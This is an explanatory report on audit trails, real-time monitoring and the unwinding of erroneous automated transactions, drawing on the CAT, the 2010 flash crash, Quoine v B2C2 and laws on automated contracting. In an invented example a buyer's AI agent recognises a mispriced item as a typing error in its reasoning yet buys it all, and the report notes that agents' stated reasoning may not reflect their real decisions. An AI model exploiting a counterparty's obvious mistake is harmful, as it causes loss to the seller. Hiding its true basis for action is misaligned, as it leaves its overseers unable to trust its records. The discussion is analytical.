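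The proposal would require most firms' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two compliant clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so the timestamps can't always show which of two trading programs acted first. For AI agents that take seconds per step, the same limit would almost always be enough to show which acted first.

An analyst quoted by Markets Media pointed out that the CAT covers only American shares and options. The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, which is a future, so if it happened again, regulators would still have to combine the CAT with separate futures data to trace it from the start.

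The CAT still took 14 years, even though it had standard products, a famous crash to justify the expense, and a regulator with power over every participant. An audit trail for all agent commerce would have none of these advantages. One marketplace, or a manufacturer and its regular suppliers, could agree on a much smaller trail in far less time.

### Seeing a failure in progress

Records that arrive six days after a crash lasting minutes are too late to help anyone stop it, though they can explain what happened. Only monitoring that compares the firms' records during the deal shortens $T_{\text{detect}}$.

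The SEC originally wanted the CAT to collect data in real time. It estimated that the system would cost about $4 billion to build, partly because of that requirement, which it dropped from the final rule. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* reports that Stephen Elston of Quantia Analytics found that live monitoring on 6 May 2010 would have produced warnings more than a minute before the worst of the crash in some stocks. FINRA, which oversees brokers, replied that the SEC had greatly overvalued real-time reporting, and that live data is less reliable than data someone has checked.

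A minute is too short for several firms to hold a meeting, but an automatic pause takes much less time. FINRA's point about reliability also applies to agents. Suppose a marketplace handles a million deals a day, and the two sides' records have a harmless mismatch in 0.5 percent of them. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would raise 5,000 false alarms a day, and staff would soon stop reading them, as Knight Capital's staff ignored the 97 emails they received. The monitor would have to flag only large mismatches, or only those in deals expensive to reverse.

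Deals in physical goods give monitoring more time to work. In the paper-cup example, the mill cut the board after 90 minutes, and the firms needed 60 minutes to agree and to cancel the orders. They therefore had to notice the mistake within 30 minutes. If software compared their records every ten minutes, the margin would be at least

$$M = 90 - (10 + 45 + 15) = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

A comparison at the end of the day would only have explained why the board was wasted.

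The records would need to include units. The café chain and the cup maker both had "40" on file, so a monitor that compared only the numbers would have found a match. If the records had read "40 cases" and "40 pallets", even simple software could have caught the error. Joined records might also shorten $T_{\text{agree}}$, since the firms wouldn't spend the first half hour working out whose order was wrong.

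### Reasons not to share

A manufacturer's records can show what it pays its suppliers and the lowest price its agent may accept. The manufacturer can protect this information by giving other firms only the records' fingerprints and producing the records themselves if there is a dispute. It should add a secret random number to each record before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, a competitor who knew that a record contained only a price of up to $1,000 could compute the fingerprints of all 100,000 possible prices and see which one matched.

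Fingerprints work for explaining a failure afterwards, but a live monitor can't compare quantities from fingerprints alone. The firms have to reveal a few details, such as the product, quantity and unit, to each other or to a third party, unless they use cryptographic methods that compare two numbers without revealing either. Those methods are slower and harder to set up. The buyer and seller usually know the details of their own order anyway, so secrecy is a bigger obstacle when a monitor follows an order through to the seller's suppliers.

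Consumers face a greater privacy risk, because a list of purchases can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Replacing names with codes, as the CAT does, reduces that risk but slows investigations, since investigators have to ask another company for the person's name. For shopping agents that may be a reasonable tradeoff, because most monitoring requires knowing what the agent did but not whom it acted for.

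Shared monitoring could also break competition law. Authorities in the United States and Europe restrict rival sellers from sharing current prices and orders, because this makes it easier for them to keep prices high. An independent operator could collect the data and send each firm only warnings about its own deals. The operator would still have to be careful about what the warnings included, because telling a firm that three other suppliers had just raised their prices would reveal the information that rivals are restricted from sharing.

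Volume is the weakest objection. Suppose agents made a billion purchases a year and each one left 20 records. A year's 20 billion records would be about 3 percent of what the CAT handles in a single trading day, and would cost about $20,000 at the CAT's rate per record. Agents' records would be longer and less uniform than records of share orders, but even at 1,000 times the cost, the trail would add only two cents to each purchase.

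### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would require some of these records. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026. It would let consumers appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms, and the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Agents would have to keep real-time records that others can audit. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, its actions and the permission its user gave it.

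In the shirt example, these duties would fall on only one of the three companies, the agent's provider, which already had a record of the instruction not to buy. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the provider's records to the retailer's and the payment service's. NIST's standards might make such a chain easier to build, but the companies would still have to use it. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't establish who pays when an agent acts without authorization.

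The bill also focuses on consumers' agents, so it would do little for a cup maker and a paper mill. The June draft would let users change agents, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Someone who switched would leave old records with the previous provider, so it matters how long that provider must keep them.

In July the bill was before the Senate's commerce committee, and Davis Wright Tremaine expected it to change there. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

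## Can completed transactions be undone?

A firm that misses its chance to stop a transaction may still be able to reverse it, which is called unwinding. This lengthens the window for intervention, because a mistake that people can cheaply undo hasn't yet done lasting harm. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier and the payment becomes final two minutes later. Firms that need 390 minutes to respond, like those in the office-chair example, are far too late. But if the payer can reverse the payment for 60 days, or 86,400 minutes, the margin is

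$$M = 86{,}400 - 390 = 86{,}010 \text{ minutes}$$

which is almost the whole 60 days. Whether a firm gets this extra time depends mostly on what it handed over and how it paid.

### Time limits, decisions and costs

| What changed hands | Time allowed for reversal | Who decides | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on an American exchange | A trader normally has 30 minutes to ask | The exchange, using price thresholds | The side that gained from the bad price gives up its gain |
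| A card payment | Often 120 days | The card issuer, then the card network if the merchant keeps contesting | The merchant if it loses, often with a fee |
| Goods a consumer bought online in the EU | 14 days after delivery | The consumer | The seller refunds the price, and the consumer often pays the return postage |
| An instant bank payment sent by mistake | No general right to reverse | The recipient | The payer, unless the recipient returns the money |
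| A stablecoin payment | No general right to reverse | The recipient | The payer, unless the recipient returns the money |
| Confidential data | None | Nobody can reverse it | The people and firms the data is about, and the firm that sent it |

Card payments are the easiest to reverse. In a chargeback, the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant, who can contest this with evidence. But the customer needs a recognized reason, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and an agent misunderstanding the customer's instructions doesn't fit neatly into either.

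Shoppers don't have to give a reason to use the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal. Since June 2026, online shops there have had to offer a withdrawal function on their sites, and a shopper's agent could presumably use it too. But the right covers only consumers and excludes custom-made goods, so it wouldn't have helped the café chain or the cup maker.

Instant payments are usually final, but banks in Britain must generally reimburse consumers and very small firms that a fraudster has tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. This does not cover someone whose agent simply pays the wrong supplier. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a fraudster tricks the agent and the agent's owner never sees the message.

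### What the exchanges cancelled

After the flash crash of May 2010, American exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The cancelled trades were at prices more than 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m., according to FOW. Many other trades at badly depressed prices stood.

Suppose a share cost $40 before the crash and soon returned to that price. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $15.90 got them back because the sale price was more than 60 percent below $40. An investor who sold the same number at $16.10, slightly less than 60 percent below, did not get them back and lost $23,900.

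The exchanges chose that threshold after the event. The existing rules set minimum price differences for cancelling a trade but let exchanges choose a higher threshold. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, said in *Opening Statement at CFTC-SEC Joint Advisory Committee Meeting* that the process was neither clear nor transparent to traders. The exchange BATS later said that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement.

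That September, the SEC (2010) approved new rules that took away much of this discretion. If an event affected five to 19 securities, exchanges would generally cancel trades at least 10 percent away from a reference price. For 20 or more, the threshold was 30 percent. Separate thresholds applied to stocks in which a circuit breaker had paused trading.

Knight Capital's faulty program traded 154 stocks in August 2012, so the higher threshold applied. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. If the same fault had affected a dozen stocks, the threshold would have been 10 percent, and a larger share of the trades might have qualified for cancellation. An error that spreads widely can therefore be harder to reverse. A plausible justification for the higher threshold is that when many stocks move at once,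 the cause is more likely to be real news.

Knight asked the SEC for an exemption so that it would bear fewer of the mistaken trades, but the SEC refused (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). In Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No “Concrete Plan” to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules*, Schapiro said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. Most of the other traders had bought or sold at fairly ordinary prices and had no reason to expect their trades to be canceled.

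Exchanges now rely more on preventing bad trades. An SEC filing (2022) proposed to make the cancellation rules permanent but to limit reviews during the main trading session, when price bands already block extreme prices. Under TXSE's rules (2026), for example, the exchange can still review trades if a stock resumes without an auction after a pause and the reference price was clearly wrong.

### Goods that sold for a penny

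Physical goods are harder to recover than shares. On 12 December 2014, a fault in software from RepricerExpress, which automatically adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon's British site, cut the prices of thousands of items to one penny for about an hour. Bargain hunters placed orders, and some small businesses feared losing tens of thousands of pounds.

Amazon cancelled most of the orders before they shipped. It couldn't cancel those its warehouses had already sent out, and some sellers asked customers to return the goods or pay the proper price.

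A hypothetical seller that ships 500 toys costing it £20 each, and receives £5 in all, loses £9,995. If half of the customers return their toys and the seller pays £4 postage for each, it recovers £5,000 worth of stock but spends £1,000 on postage, leaving it about £6,000 worse off. If Amazon had cancelled all 500 orders before they shipped, the seller would have lost only some sales.

The practical deadline for intervening was therefore dispatch, although the right to ask for the goods back might last much longer. Faster warehouses shorten the time available to intervene before dispatch, even if the pricing software stays the same.

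### Quoine v B2C2

A platform that can reverse a trade may not have the right to do so. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading case on such reversals of trades between trading programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98 percent of the market-making trades on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders in the market between ether and bitcoin. Over six days, the supply of orders there ran down.

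Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, the platform's software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too few market prices to work from. This was about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

The programs completed 13 trades. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received 3,092 bitcoin, worth nearly $4 million at the time. Quoine noticed the next day, cancelled the trades and moved the coins back, which it could do easily because it ran both sides' accounts. If B2C2 had already withdrawn the bitcoin, Quoine could not have retrieved it this way.

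B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. A separate risk statement on Quoine's website said it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement wasn't part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. In a deal between people, a court would ask what the other side knew when it agreed, but nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until they were over.

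The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it could only do what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set it up to do. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. They would also count anything that Boonen or someone running the program learned after it was written, up to the time of the trades.

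Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he lowered it twice, eventually from 50 bitcoin to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and didn't know that Quoine's system had failed. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts already existed by then, so what he now knew came too late to affect whether they could be undone.

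The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much, so B2C2 could claim only money. Quoine had reversed the trades in a day, but the appeal ruling came almost three years later.

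One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the circumstances. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did. Mance would have allowed the reversal because nobody had suffered from it and no outsider had acquired the bitcoin.

The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, because a firm can resell what it bought without worrying that a judge will later undo the purchase because the price was too good. Mance's approach prevents a huge windfall from an obvious fault, but leads to more arguments about what is obvious.

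### When a language model sets the price

The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose its price. In an invented example, a furniture shop's agent offers 40 chairs at $4 each instead of $400. A buyer's agent, instructed to get the best price it can, writes in its private reasoning that the price must be a typing error, then orders all 40 chairs before the shop notices. The shop stands to lose $15,840.

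The model's developer had never heard of the shop, the employee who wrote the instructions had an ordinary business purpose, and the buyer's manager was asleep. If a court considers only what these people knew, the sale probably stands, even though the agent identified the mistake in its reasoning. Under Mance's test, the shop would have a good chance of cancelling the sale because any reasonable buyer would have recognized the error.

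The Singapore court did not decide such a case. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem for systems that act without a person in the loop.

The law could treat what the agent wrote as its owner's knowledge, much as it often treats an employee's knowledge as the company's. But an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to its decision. The rule would also give firms a reason to choose agents that keep no record of their reasoning, which would make failures harder to investigate.

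The majority's test covers a buyer that discovers its agent is exploiting typing errors and leaves it running. Deliberately avoiding the records wouldn't necessarily help, because Singapore law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A firm that honestly never looks is safer, which weakens the incentive to monitor agents even though early detection matters so much.

Mance's test seems easier to apply to agents, since it doesn't require finding a programmer whose intentions explain the price. It would still do little to help undo the paper cup order, because 2,000 cases is a clear mistake only to someone who knows that the café chain usually buys 40.

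### Laws on automated contracts

Most US states have had a rule on errors in automated deals for decades. It comes from section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that those states adopted. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is Maine's version of that section.

Individuals have the strongest protection when they make a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a web shop's ordering system. They can cancel the transaction if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also promptly report the mistake, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and have gained no benefit from what they received. The parties can't waive this right by contract.

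A shop can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation screen. The right to cancel also covers only errors by a person, so it doesn't help when the buyer's agent makes the mistake. And buyers can't use it to undo a purchase of information they have already read, because access to the information is itself a benefit.

Another part of section 10 is more useful between two firms. If they agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that firm can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. Suppose the café chain and the cup maker had agreed to check every order's quantity and units against the buyer's plan. If only the café chain had done its part, it could probably have cancelled. In most other cases under section 10, the contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

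The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a newer model, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties agree otherwise, what an automated system does counts as an action of the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected.

An optional article softens the rule. The other party can't rely on an action if two things are true:

1. The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
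2. The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The article covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so applying it doesn't require finding a programmer. In the chair example, the shop could argue that it had no reason to expect a $4 price and that the buyer should have realized this. The drafters considered a separate rule on whose state of mind counts but left that question to judges, so the buyer could still reply that nobody on its side was watching.

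The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn how agents fail. The firm in the earlier example expects its agent to get about five orders a month wrong but can't predict which ones. A court would have to decide whether expecting some errors means expecting the one in dispute.

A model law has no force until a country adopts it. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting and builds on UNCITRAL's texts, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal.

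Rules specifically for purchases by AI agents are at an early stage. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but this doesn't determine when a purchase can be reversed. In June 2026, Breeden said that disputes and liability for erroneous payments were among the biggest unresolved issues, and that the British Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents.

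### One reversal leads to another

Cancelling one deal can damage another that depended on it. Suppose that during the 2010 crash a trader bought 1,000 shares at $15 and immediately resold them at $30, for a profit of $15,000. The price then returned to its pre-crash level of $40. The exchange cancelled the purchase because its price was more than 60 percent below $40, but it didn't cancel the sale. The trader then had to buy 1,000 shares at $40 to deliver the ones they had sold at $30, for a loss of $10,000.

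According to the SEC, four of the nine comment letters on the 2010 rules favored correcting the price over cancelling the trade. If the exchange had raised the purchase price from $15 to $16, the trader would have kept the shares and made $14,000. But the original seller would have received only $1,000 more, so correcting the price protects later deals better than it compensates the victim.

The same choice exists for goods. If the cup maker has already resold part of a mistaken order of board, changing the price may work better than demanding the board back. In many countries, an honest buyer who paid for goods can keep them even if a court could cancel the deal through which the seller got them. Cancelling that deal then won't recover the goods, so the firms earlier in the chain have to settle the loss in money.

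Time limits also differ between transactions in a supply chain. A shopper might dispute a card payment for a $500 winter coat 100 days after an agent bought it, while the shop's right to return unsold coats to the manufacturer ended after 30. The shop refunds the shopper and is left with an out-of-season coat. A long refund period gives the shopper more time to undo a purchase, but some of the cost falls on whichever firm has the shortest right of return.

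Cancellations can multiply in the same way as the wrong prices in Nagaraj and Lee's model. If each one causes an average of 0.9 others, a single cancellation leads to ten in total, including the first. Agents may raise this average if they buy supplies for each order as it arrives, because that leaves little spare stock to absorb a cancelled sale. But they could also lower it by quickly finding another customer for the goods.

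### Carelessness, fraud and too many claims

A firm that can reverse all its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Knight's loss gave other trading firms a strong incentive to test their software, and cancelling all of Knight's mistaken trades would have weakened that incentive. A cancellation fee like the one for the mattresses would keep some of the incentive without ruining a firm over one error.

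Easy reversal also makes fraud easier. A customer can keep a $100 pair of headphones and get a refund by claiming that an agent bought them without permission. If the headphones cost the shop $95, it makes $5 on an honest sale and loses $95 on the fraudulent one, which is the profit from 19 sales. The shop has a better chance of contesting the claim if it can obtain evidence linking an instruction to the purchase, but gathering that evidence could cost more than the headphones are worth.

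Even honest claims can overwhelm the people who handle them. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents of one in 200 of a service's 10 million users buy the wrong item. That produces 50,000 disputes. At 20 minutes each, a team of 100 people working eight hours a day would need about 21 working days to review them:

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 20}{60 \times 8 \times 100} \approx 21$$

Agents could file all of these claims within minutes, so automating only the customers' side would make the queue longer. A backlog matters more for goods in transit than for card refunds, because fewer orders can be cancelled cheaply with each day of waiting.

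Under the 2010 rules, exchanges review events that affect many stocks on their own initiative and apply the same percentage threshold to every trade, so they don't have to judge 20,000 complaints separately. A marketplace could similarly cancel every unshipped order that a faulty version of an agent placed during a set period. It would need to know which agent placed each order and to have written the cancellation rule into its terms beforehand. Quoine failed to put such a rule in its terms.
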